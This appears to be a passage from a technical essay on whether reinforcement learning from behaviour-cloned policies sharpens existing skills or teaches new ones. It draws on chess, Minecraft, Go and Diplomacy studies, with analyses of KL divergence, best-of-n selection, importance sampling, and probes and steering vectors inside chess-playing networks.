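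### Forced mates of one to five moves

In a forced mate, one player can checkmate within a fixed number of moves whatever the opponent does. At each turn of the known solution, Miłosz and colleagues added up the policy's probabilities for all the winning moves, usually just one. They then multiplied these sums along the line, taking the opponent's replies from the solution. The result is the chance of sampling the complete mate in one attempt. They used 20,000 positions for each length up to four moves and 4,465 for five, and averaged with the geometric mean:

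| Network | 1 move | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.915 | 0.819 | 0.615 | 0.344 | 0.161 |
| No safeguard | 0.993 | 0.896 | 0.492 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Bonus for spreading probability | 0.399 | 0.187 | 0.102 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Alternative penalty | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.721 | 0.370 | 0.126 |
| Main penalty | 0.954 | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.411 | 0.169 |

Compounding explains only part of the starting network's decline. If the network gave every move in a five-move mate the 0.915 probability it gives a mate in one, its probability of completing the line would be 0.64, not 0.161. The early moves of a long mate must therefore be harder for it to find. After the first move and the reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, which the network completes with probability 0.344. Dividing 0.161 by 0.344 gives an estimate of about 0.47 for its probability of playing that first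 move. The estimate is rough because the two sets contain different puzzles.

The network trained with the main penalty beats the starting network at every length, but its margin shrinks from about 20% at four moves to 5% at five. Self-play without a safeguard made the network almost certain to play mates in one, but cut its chance of sampling a mate in five to a fifteenth of what it had been. When it always played its top move, the same network solved 79.2% of the mates in four, up from 77.2%, even though its chance of sampling a typical one fell from 0.344 to 0.107.

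### Gaining some solutions and abandoning others

The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the probabilities and converts the result back to a probability, so a few values near zero lower it sharply but barely change the arithmetic mean. On the puzzles rated 2400 or higher, the network trained without a safeguard had the highest arithmetic mean of any network, 0.60, but a geometric mean of 0.01. The starting network's arithmetic and geometric means were 0.30 and 0.20, respectively.

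Ten hypothetical puzzles are enough to reproduce that gap. If a policy gives six of the solutions a probability of 0.99 each and the other four 0.00001 each, the arithmetic mean is 0.594 and the geometric mean is 0.0099. Such a policy solves six puzzles almost every time and almost never solves the other four.

The arithmetic mean, which is the average success rate of one sampled attempt, doubled. But with top-move play, where a network always plays its most probable move, the starting network already solved 60.0% of these puzzles, and the network without a safeguard solved 60.5%. Training had brought sampled play up to about the level the starting network could reach with top-move play, which is what sharpening would do. The totals alone don't prove that both networks solved the same puzzles.

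The other measurements of the network trained without a safeguard also fit a collapse. Miłosz and colleagues found that it took about 22,000 different lines of four half-moves from the opening position to cover 95% of the starting network's probability. After training, a single line held 99.9% of the probability.

The geometric mean has its own bias. A drop from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it as much as a drop from certainty to one in a thousand, although few experimenters would notice the first drop. Also reporting the share of solutions above a stated threshold, such as one in 256, would help. For the network trained with the main penalty, both means rose on the hard puzzles, to 0.53 and 0.24, so it gained solutions without losing many.

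### Thousands of actions in Minecraft

Reaching the goal takes far more steps in Minecraft, where players gather materials and turn them into tools. The game generates a new world for each episode. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a clone on about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. The videos don't record the players' key presses or mouse movements, so the researchers first trained another network to infer them from the images. The clone sees the screen and acts 20 times a second.

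The goal of reinforcement learning was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, or 12,000 actions. A player has to chop wood, turn it into planks and sticks, and build a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe. The player uses that to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, then uses the stone pickaxe to mine iron ore. The player smelts the ore in a furnace, makes an iron pickaxe, and digs for diamonds.

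Getting even the first log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that attacks with probability 0.5 at each step would complete this sequence about once in 10^18 tries, and one that attacks with probability 0.95 would complete it 5% of the time. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the RL agent's attack probability in front of a tree is often above 99.99%, which is high enough to complete the sequence more than 99% of the time.

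Baker and colleagues also made a second clone by training the broad one further on videos of the first minutes of play. The results were:

| Policy | Length of episode | Items obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Broad clone | 60 minutes | 0.19 crafting tables on average, no tools |
| Early-game clone | 60 minutes | About 0.48 crafting tables on average, no new kinds of item |
| RL from random weights | 10 minutes | Almost nothing, apart from occasional sticks |
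| RL from the broad clone | 10 minutes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| RL from the early-game clone | 10 minutes | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

The clones' crafting rates come from a network with 500 million parameters, but the reinforcement learning runs used one with 248 million to save computation, so the rates don't describe the exact starting point of those runs. The smaller broad clones crafted more, and one with 71 million parameters made a few wooden tools.

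The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, so it didn't have to complete the whole sequence by chance before it could learn. Suppose a task has ten stages and the clone passes each stage it reaches one time in a hundred. It would complete the task once in 10^20 episodes. With a reward at every stage, the policy first learns to pass the first stage reliably, then has a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing the second, and so on. Training lasted about 1.4 million episodes, so the agent could have passed even a stage with a 1-in-10,000 success rate about 140 times.

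This works only if no stage is too rare. Baker and colleagues think the run from the broad clone stalled because that clone was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. The run from the early-game clone got past this point. Before reinforcement learning, that clone had made the same kinds of items as the broad clone, only more of them, so a list of the items each could make didn't show its advantage. They ran each condition only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

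### What no successes in n episodes can show

If an agent succeeds with probability p in each episode, n independent episodes all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in n episodes more than 95% of the time.

Baker and colleagues averaged the broad clone's results over 2,500 hour-long episodes and found that it got no further than crafting tables. If it made no wooden pickaxe in any of them, it probably makes one in no more than 0.12% of episodes. This limit also applies to ten-minute episodes, since a pickaxe made in the first ten minutes of the hour would have counted.

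That is enough to separate the clone from the RL agent on iron pickaxes. At 0.12%, the clone would need about 1,300 attempts to have the same 80% chance of success that the agent has in one. The comparison is much weaker for diamond pickaxes, where the clone would need only 21 attempts at that rate to match the agent's 2.5%. The clone's true rate is surely far lower, because it would have to make all the earlier tools first, but 2,500 failures are too few to show how much lower.

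They also don't show that reinforcement learning had nothing to build on. A behaviour that occurs in 0.12% of episodes would appear about 1,700 times in 1.4 million training episodes, even if the policy never improved. To bring that number down to three, the researchers would have to test the clone for about as many episodes as the training run used.

Small samples can also make a rare behavior look common. Jucys and colleagues gave the RL agent enough logs for a crafting table and watched it drop them and go looking for trees. They saw this on their first try, then needed more than 500 episodes to see it again.

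### Rates that do not multiply

When a sequence is too rare to observe, its rate can be estimated by multiplying the rates of its steps, provided each rate is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Multiplication was exact for the 40-move chess line because each 0.5 was the probability of a move given all the earlier ones. The Minecraft item rates are instead measured over all episodes. The RL agent's 20% for diamonds already includes the episodes in which it failed to make an iron pickaxe, so multiplying 80%, 20% and 2.5% would count the same failures repeatedly.

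These rates imply that the agent finds diamonds in about a quarter of the episodes in which it makes an iron pickaxe, and makes a diamond pickaxe in about one in eight of the episodes in which it finds diamonds. Baker and colleagues gave human players the same goal with a longer limit of 20 minutes, and the players obtained an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, diamonds in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. They too found diamonds about a quarter of the time once they had the iron pickaxe, but then made the diamond pickaxe four times out of five. The agent's weakness seems to be the last step, which requires three diamonds and enough time to use them, though the players' longer episodes may explain part of the difference.

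Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can misestimate the success rate of the whole sequence, even when each rate measures a separate step. Suppose half of all worlds are easy, with a 90% chance of success at each of five steps, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each step succeeds half the time on average, so multiplying gives 3%. The true rate for all five is almost 30%, nearly all of it from the easy worlds. A time limit can make the estimate too high instead. If an agent always succeeds at each of three jobs but needs four minutes for each, multiplying gives 100%, but the agent will never finish all three in ten minutes.

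### Whether a new combination is a new skill

If the clone can already perform every step and reinforcement learning teaches it the right order, the result could count as a new skill, because being able to perform the steps doesn't mean knowing their order. Ten steps can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, and perhaps only one makes a pickaxe. The result could also count as elicitation, meaning that training only drew out an ability the clone already had.

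Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a test for this. They taught a language model 25 functions that each transform a string of text, for instance by reordering or filtering its characters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model couldn't guess what they did. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in succession, rewarding only correct final answers. The test problems combined functions that they had left out of the reinforcement learning.

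Success on chains of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had trained only on pairs. A control model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions solved about 90% of them. If chaining functions added no errors, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the chains of three, but it solved fewer than 25% of the pairs and almost none of the chains of three. These estimates are rough, since a function's output may be a harder string than the ones in the single-function problems, but the gap is far too large for errors on single functions to be the main cause. The control model lacked the ability to combine the functions. In the 40-move chess example, by contrast, compounding errors accounted for the whole failure.

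Training on the model's own correct answers to the same pairs reached 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on threes, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, most of the remaining failures were mistakes about a single function.

Yuan and colleagues report that the starting model almost always failed on the hardest problems, even with repeated attempts. Repeated attempts matter because a model with a 5% chance of solving a three in one attempt would have a 56% chance within 16, if all the problems were equally hard. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide a stronger comparison in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. When simplifying logical circuits, their trained model could find short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. In a simpler setting, where they could check each step, training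 first made the individual steps more reliable and then merged several of them into valid shortcuts.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers and reached the opposite conclusion. They taught some models to work forwards from the starting value, some to work backwards from the result, and some to do either. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the models with one method levelled off at 50–60%, while those with both learned which method suited which problem and reached at least 95%. No model invented a third method. The models learned to carry out longer chains, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues count this as improving an existing method, so they disagree with Yuan and colleagues partly about what to call new.

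The conflict with *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) is more factual. In its experiments on writing small programs, models learned to combine operations by training on a handful of worked examples that allowed no shortcut. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

The choice of training problems explains some of the negative results. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, much like the control model that had practised only single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training only on those skills may not be enough to learn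 the combined tasks.

Even the positive results could be explained by elicitation. Yuan and colleagues' language model had presumably seen many nested function calls in ordinary code, so it may have already known how to evaluate them and only failed to apply this to the new functions. Training the model on its own correct answers didn't draw out the ability, but other methods might have.

The case for elicitation is stronger in Minecraft, because the videos used to train the clone showed people carrying out the steps in order. Baker and colleagues suggest that the clone may have had a "latent ability" to smelt iron that it never got the chance to use. When they removed a penalty for departing from the clone, the agent learned to make only the four items that the early-game clone already made, probably because it forgot the later steps before it could earn rewards for them. Further imitation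 also led the broad clone to complete more of the steps. After training on about 420 hours of people building houses, it made wooden and stone tools, but it made the stone tools only if it had first learned from the full 70,000 hours of video.

A more direct test would start the early-game clone beside a furnace with ore and fuel, and count how often it smelts the iron. If it succeeded once in 20 tries, reinforcement learning probably needed only to get it to the furnace with the right materials and make smelting reliable. If it failed all 2,500 tries, its success rate would probably be below 0.12%, and the case that reinforcement learning taught it to smelt would be much stronger.

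## Measuring how far the RL policy has moved from the clone

A test such as starting the Minecraft agent beside a furnace requires someone to choose the behaviour in advance, but KL divergence does not. It compares the probabilities that the RL policy and the clone assign to every available move and gives one number, in nats. The size of that number doesn't reliably distinguish sharpening from new skill, because sharpening can produce a large divergence and a valuable new move can add very little to it.

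### Two directions

For policies P and Q in one position,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over the legal moves. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the probability under P. The total is zero only if the policies are identical. Because the weights come from P, the order matters. The RL-first divergence puts the RL policy in the place of P, and the clone-first divergence puts the clone there.

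In the first section's example, the clone gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and sharpening changed these to 0.658, 0.337 and 0.005. The KL divergence from the RL policy to the clone has terms of 0.181, −0.058 and −0.015, which add up to about 0.11 nats. The divergence from the clone to the RL policy is 0.23 nats, mostly because of move C, which the sharpened policy almost never plays.

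| RL policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | RL-first | Clone-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpens | 0.658, 0.337, 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Reorders | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| Narrowly swaps the top two | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The last policy's top move differs from the clone's, a change that sharpening a single position can never produce. Yet the last policy is less than a tenth as far from the clone as the sharpened policy is.

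The clone-first divergence is especially sensitive to the RL policy dropping moves to which the clone gave substantial probability. If the clone gives one move 0.7 and another 0.3, and the RL policy cuts the second to one in a million, the clone-first divergence is 3.5 nats and the RL-first divergence only 0.36. The RL-first divergence is especially sensitive to the RL policy playing moves to which the clone gave low probability. If the RL policy raises a move from 0.0001 to 0.9 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the RL-first divergence is 8.0 nats and the clone-first divergence 2.3. Researchers often call these directions "forward" and "reverse", but conventions differ on which is which.

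RL-first divergence is therefore more useful than clone-first divergence for spotting moves to which the clone gave low probability. It also stays small under extreme sharpening. If a policy always plays a move to which the clone gave probability 0.5, its RL-first divergence is 0.69 nats, while its clone-first divergence is infinite.

### Adding up over a game

The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so the log ratio of two policies' probabilities for that game is the sum of the log ratios for each move. The opponent's moves cancel if both policies face the same opponent. The divergence between the two distributions over whole games is therefore the expected sum of the per-position divergences, averaged over games played by the policy that comes first in the divergence.

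An RL-first figure should therefore be computed from positions that the RL policy reaches, and a clone-first figure from positions that the clone reaches. Suppose an RL policy has learned to avoid rook endgames and has forgotten how to play them. The loss will show up in the clone's games but not in the RL policy's own. In Minecraft, by contrast, the clone hardly ever stands at a furnace with iron ore, so its episodes contain almost no evidence about how the two policies differ there.

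An average over moves also doesn't show whether the policy made one large change per game or small changes throughout. If the policy always plays a move that the clone plays 1% of the time, the divergence in that position is 4.6 nats. If that happens once in 40 moves and nothing else changes, the average is about 0.12 nats per move. A policy that diverged by 0.12 nats in every position would have the same average, but it could raise a 1% move to no more than about 9% in any position.

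### How far selection can move a policy

If the clone makes n independent attempts and we keep only the one with the highest score, the distance between the distribution of kept attempts and the clone's own distribution has a simple upper bound.

Order all possible attempts from worst to best, and let u be an attempt's position in that order, measured as the share of the clone's probability that lies below it. For a single attempt, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, values near 1 are more likely, and the ratio of the new probability to the old is n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that ratio is

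ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. This is an RL-first divergence, with the selected attempts in the place of the RL policy.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, assuming a finite number of possible outcomes and no ties in score. Earlier papers had treated it as exact. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however large n is, because selection can at most produce the better outcome every time. The formula is nearly exact when every outcome is so improbable that n attempts rarely repeat one. It therefore overstates the distance for most single chess moves but fits long lines of play well. Games that end only in a win or a loss produce ties, but the bound still holds if ties are broken at random.

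The proof holds whether an outcome is one move, a complete puzzle solution or a ten-minute Minecraft episode, but the choice greatly affects the total. Picking the best of 16 candidates at each of 40 moves could move a policy by up to 73 nats over the game, while picking the best of 16 whole games moves it by at most 1.84 nats, or 0.046 a move. In a match, picking whole games also favors games where the opponent made mistakes, so no policy for one player could reproduce the distribution of selected games.

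A policy more than 1.84 nats from the clone cannot be the clone's best of 16, but a policy well within that bound can still do something that the clone's best of 16 would almost never do. Suppose the clone gives a move a probability of 0.0001 and the RL policy plays it 10% of the time. The divergence is only 0.60 nats, but selection from 16 attempts can multiply the probability of any outcome by 16 at most, which would raise the probability of this move to 0.16%.

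### How many samples it takes to imitate the RL policy

Another way to get from the clone to the RL policy is importance sampling, which weights each of the clone's attempts in proportion to the RL policy's probability for it divided by the clone's. The weighted attempts then have the same averages as the RL policy's own. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this takes on the order of exp(KL) samples, where KL is the RL-first divergence.

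Under the theorem, the error with e^(KL+t) samples shrinks as t grows. With e^(KL−t) samples, the weights usually add up to too little, so the estimate fails even for a quantity that always equals 1. Both parts of the theorem include a term for how often the log-ratio strays from its average, the KL divergence, so the rule is sharp only if the log-ratio usually stays close to that average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also notes this gap between the theorem and the simple threshold in its abstract. The clone must also give some probability to everything the RL policy does, which a softmax guarantees.

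These results also hold for any kind of outcome, including whole games. In the earlier 40-move line, reinforcement learning raised the probability of each winning move from 0.5 to 0.95. Treating each turn as a choice between the winning move and one alternative gives a divergence of 0.49 nats per move, or 19.8 nats for the line. Reweighting would therefore take roughly 390 million attempts. The log-ratio typically varies by about 4 nats between attempts, so the true requirement could be some 60 times higher or lower. Chatterjee and Diaconis work through a similar case with independent trials, where the divergence grows in proportion to the number of trials but the variation grows only with the square root of that number.

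Estimating how often one particular event happens can take far more samples. Reweighting the clone's attempts can recover the RL policy's 13% success rate on the whole line only if the clone produces the perfect line, which takes about a trillion attempts. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate theorem for this case, in which the exponent in the required sample size is the distance from the clone to the RL policy's successful attempts alone, here 40 × ln 2, or 27.7 nats.

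The exp(KL) rule is least accurate when a policy mixes ordinary play with something rare, which can happen when the agent learns a rare new skill. For the move whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.1, exp(0.60) is less than 2, but the clone would need about 10,000 samples to play the move once. The log-ratio is close to zero for most of the RL policy's choices and 6.9 for the new move, so the average of 0.60 describes neither.

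### Distances in the chess experiments

Miłosz and colleagues measured both divergences between the policies their Leela networks actually played and the starting network's policy at its ordinary temperature. They also measured how much probability each policy gave to the starting network's five most likely moves.

| Network | Temperature | Clone-first, nats | RL-first, nats | Probability on the starting network's top five |
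|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Starting network | Adjusted | 8.38 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| No safeguard | Ordinary | 7.59 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| No safeguard | Adjusted | 11.04 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Bonus for spreading probability | Ordinary | 1.26 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Bonus for spreading probability | Adjusted | 2.38 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Alternative penalty | Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
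| Alternative penalty | Adjusted | 6.56 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Main penalty | Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Main penalty | Adjusted | 6.42 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The starting network with the adjusted temperature (second row) has learned nothing, yet it lies 8.38 nats from the clone in one direction and 0.81 in the other, further than any network trained with a penalty. The main variant at ordinary temperature moved only 0.22 and 0.12 nats but gained more in sampled play, 501 Elo points against 361. Ranking these two networks by distance would put them in the wrong order for both strength and learning.

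One position shows why the average clone-first divergence is as high as 8.38. In the endgame with a temperature of 0.008, the starting network gave 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate, and sharpening cut that probability to roughly e^−119. That move alone adds about 31 nats to the position's clone-first divergence, while the RL-first divergence is under 0.4. If a quarter of positions were like this one, they would account for nearly all of the average. The average is large mostly because sharpening pushed the probabilities of some moves so close to zero in games that were already decided.

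The reweighting rule gives an equally odd result. Over 40 moves at 0.81 nats each, the total is about 32 nats, so imitating the sharpened network by reweighting the starting network's games would take around a hundred trillion games. Changing the starting network's temperature produces the same policy immediately. The exponential of the divergence estimates how many games this one method of imitation needs, and is a poor measure of how much information the change required.

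As with the entropies, each row averages over the positions its own policy reached, so comparisons between rows need care. The main variant at ordinary temperature had a slightly lower entropy than the starting network, yet put less probability on the starting network's top five moves (0.77 against 0.81). It may have moved probability to other moves, or its games may have led to positions where the starting network was less sure. The table doesn't show which. The clone-first column also combines the clone's probabilities with positions from other policies' games, so multiplying it by the length of a game doesn't give the divergence between the clone's games and theirs. Running every network on one fixed set of positions, in addition to its own games, would make the rows easier to compare, and running them on the starting network's games would make it possible to calculate that divergence.

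### Penalties that keep the distance small

A small distance from the clone may only reflect a limit imposed by the training procedure. Many RL recipes subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight times the divergence from the clone. The best policy under this penalty can't diverge from the clone by more than its gain in reward divided by the weight, because otherwise the clone would have a higher penalized reward. With a weight of 0.1, if that policy's expected reward is 0.05 above the clone's, then regardless of what it learned, it has moved at most half a nat.

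A distance is hard to interpret without the penalty weight, because the weight also determines how much better a move must be before the policy favours it. By the earlier formula for the odds under an RL-first penalty, a single better move to which the clone gives 1% becomes the favourite once its expected score exceeds that of the alternatives by about 4.6 times the weight. At a weight of 0.01, as in the Leela runs, that is about five percentage points. At a weight of 0.1 it would be 46 points, and the policy would still rarely play most of the good moves that the clone rarely plays, even if training had shown that they were better.

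The penalty may still help an agent learn more. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, started as a clone of human players and then trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from that clone. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested the components of this method on one map and one match-up. The clone was rated 936 Elo. Reinforcement learning from the clone's weights raised this to 1,020 without the penalty and 1,400 with it. They used the penalty to help the agent explore. They reasoned that a player who has mastered ground units gets worse when first trying aircraft, so without some pull towards human play the agent would stop trying them.

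The Minecraft agent also needed its penalty for moving away from the clone. When Baker and colleagues trained it without one, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. In both cases, the agent trained with the penalty went on to do more new things. An agent trained without it could well end up further from the clone despite having learned less, because forgetting also increases the distance.

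### Stronger play that stays close to people

Search can also make a clone much stronger without taking it far from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, ran a tree search on top of human clones in chess and Go. The search used only 50 simulations a move and followed the clone's probabilities as AlphaGo's search does. They point out that this kind of search approximately maximises expected reward minus a clone-first penalty, and that the exploration constant c controls the penalty's weight.

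They then checked how often the top move matched the human's:

| Players predicted | Clone alone | Clone with search, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The search won more than 85% of its games against the clone, and more than 90% at some settings, while predicting human moves better than the clone did. Both sides sampled moves at temperature 1, so some of that margin probably comes from sharpening. The gain in prediction can't come from sharpening the clone's move probabilities in each position. That gain is small for the weakest players and largest for the strongest, which fits the authors' suggestion that stronger players plan further ahead.

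These programs played less like the clone and more like the people it imitated. A clone models its players imperfectly, so a policy that moves away from the clone may be moving closer to the players. The clone was not trained further with reinforcement learning, and its weights never changed. The extra strength came from looking ahead and from a network that evaluates positions.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to read one another's intentions from their moves, which gives an agent a different reason to stay close to the clone. Jacob and colleagues used a search with an explicit RL-first penalty. At a weight of 0.1, it matched human moves about as often as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. At a weight of 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same kind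 of search with no penalty and predicted human moves better. For convenience, they used the opposite direction of KL from the chess and Go search, and they found that the direction mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

Two agents trained by self-play without such a penalty matched human moves only 29.1% and 37.8% of the time. Earlier work had found that the first played very well with copies of itself but poorly with human-like partners. Much of its distance from people therefore reflected different conventions about how to cooperate. Policies can be far apart without differing in skill, as with two groups of drivers who keep to opposite sides of the road.

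*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent trained by self-play reinforcement learning with a penalty that kept its search close to a clone of human play. The penalty's weight varied at random during planning, to represent players who stick more or less closely to human habits, and the agent itself played with a low weight. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. This is strong evidence that an agent can play a cooperative game at expert level while being kept close to human play, but it doesn't separate what reinforcement learning taught the policy from what search added during the games.

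### Predicting human moves as a coarser distance

The accuracy figures above also give a rough measure of distance. Computing them takes only recorded games and a policy's top move, so they can be used even when the clone's probabilities are unavailable. Sharpening within a position doesn't affect them, which is an advantage over KL for this question. But changes below the top move don't affect them either, and a narrow swap between two good moves counts as much as a complete reversal.

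AlphaGo Zero is a useful baseline because it started from random weights and never saw a human game. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on the KGS games of strong amateurs. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network's top move matched the professional's 54.3% of the time. The self-taught network's matched 49.0% of the time after three days of training, and a larger self-taught network's matched 51.3% after forty days. With search, the self-taught player became stronger than the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

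"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" suggests that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The accuracy figures only modestly support this. A gap of three to five percentage points is small beside the difference in strength, and the larger network, which trained longer, matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller one. The human-trained network's accuracy fell by more than six points between amateur test games (60.4%) and professional ones, so changing the population of human players affected accuracy more than training without human games did.

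A network trained without human data matches professionals' moves about half the time, presumably because many positions have one good move that both find. An RL policy that started as a clone and still matches people half the time may therefore owe none of that agreement to the cloning. Two networks with similar scores can also play very differently. If one matches the professional's move in 54.3% of positions and the other in 49.0%, they could both match it in as few as 3.3% of positions.

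AlphaGo Master would make a closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from a network trained on human games. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The published table of prediction accuracies omits Master. If Master matched professionals' moves no more often than AlphaGo Zero did, that would suggest reinforcement learning had erased most of the clone's particular habits. A figure near 54% would be harder to interpret, because Master could have kept those habits or learned good moves that people also play.

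## Probing cloned networks for competence they do not show in play

All the tests so far use only a network's moves or move probabilities. Suppose two clones both give a winning sacrifice a probability of 1%. The first clone's middle layers carry a signal that the sacrifice wins, but its later layers lower the probability because the players it imitates usually miss the move. The second clone has no such signal. Reinforcement learning would have less to change in the first clone, because it would only need to adjust how an existing signal affects the choice of move. The earlier tests would give both clones the same result in this position, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the networks to tell them apart.

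### Training a probe and checking it

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. Both models are clones of human players, and their input is a list of moves with no picture of the board. The larger model has 16 layers, each producing 512 activations per character.

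To test whether the models represent the state of the board, Karvonen ran them on 10,000 games from outside their training data and recorded their activations and the true contents of each square. A square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, which makes 13 possibilities. For each square, a probe computes 13 scores, each a weighted sum of the 512 activations, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the network's. On another 10,000 games, the best probes identified a square's contents 99.6% of the time.

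That figure needs a baseline, because half the squares are empty at the start of a game and more become empty later. Karvonen therefore trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and they reached 74.7%. The difference between the two figures comes from training. The probe must also be simple, because one as complex as a chess engine could work out the best move itself from any record of the position, and its success would reveal nothing about the clone.

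The same method can recover information that the text never states. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time with the larger model and 69.3% with the random copy.

### Changing the signal

A network may carry information that it doesn't use. For example, one activation might record whether a knight attacks the queen, while the output layer multiplies that activation by zero. A probe could then detect the attack perfectly, but erasing the activation would not change any move. This can easily happen in networks where each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, because information from early layers tends to stay there whether or not later layers use it.

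The next step is therefore to alter the activations and see whether play changes. Karvonen chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted a multiple of the probe's weights for that piece on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the model relied on this signal, it should then choose moves that would be legal with the piece gone. The share of such moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%, so the signal guides the model's moves. The edit also blurred the model's record of some other pieces, which may explain part of the remaining 8%.

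### Adding and subtracting playing strength

Karvonen used a similar edit to change how well the models played. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding a multiple of this strength vector should push a model towards predicting strong players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Each version played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, which is rated around 1300. The scores count a draw as half a win:

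| Model | Opening | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | Standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After a random opening, the larger model lost most of its strength, and adding the vector restored about half of what it had lost. The vector is the same in every position, so it can't specify which move to play, and the ability to find the better moves must already have been in the weights. Karvonen suggests that the model treats random opening moves as a sign of weak players and then predicts weak play. His strength probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

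The gains from the standard opening are much less impressive. Karvonen reports the best result from several settings of the vector, which probably inflates the gains a little. The worse play after subtracting the vector is also weak evidence, because many kinds of damage would make a model play worse, though he checked that over 98% of its moves remained legal.

Some of the gain after random openings could be sharpening, if the vector also concentrates the model's probabilities. Playing the unchanged model at a low temperature from the same openings would test this. If sharpening explains little of the gain, comparisons between a clone and an RL policy could mislead, because reinforcement learning from odd starting positions could teach the policy to ignore the signs of weak play. The policy would then win far more games, and its top move would change in many positions, without any new knowledge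 of chess.

### Maia-2 set to a low rating

Karvonen's models have to infer a player's strength from the moves, whereas Maia-2 receives it as an input. An experimenter can therefore change the rating Maia-2 imitates while keeping the position and weights fixed. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did this in *Playing Dumb* to test whether a low rating removes knowledge from the network's activations or changes how the network uses it.

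The researchers collected 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2's top move changes once as the rating rises, from a worse move to the engine's best move. At the lowest rating setting, the chosen move had to lower the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They also wrote a program that labels 172 yes-or-no concepts from the board alone, such as whether a knight forks two more valuable pieces, or whether an enemy piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

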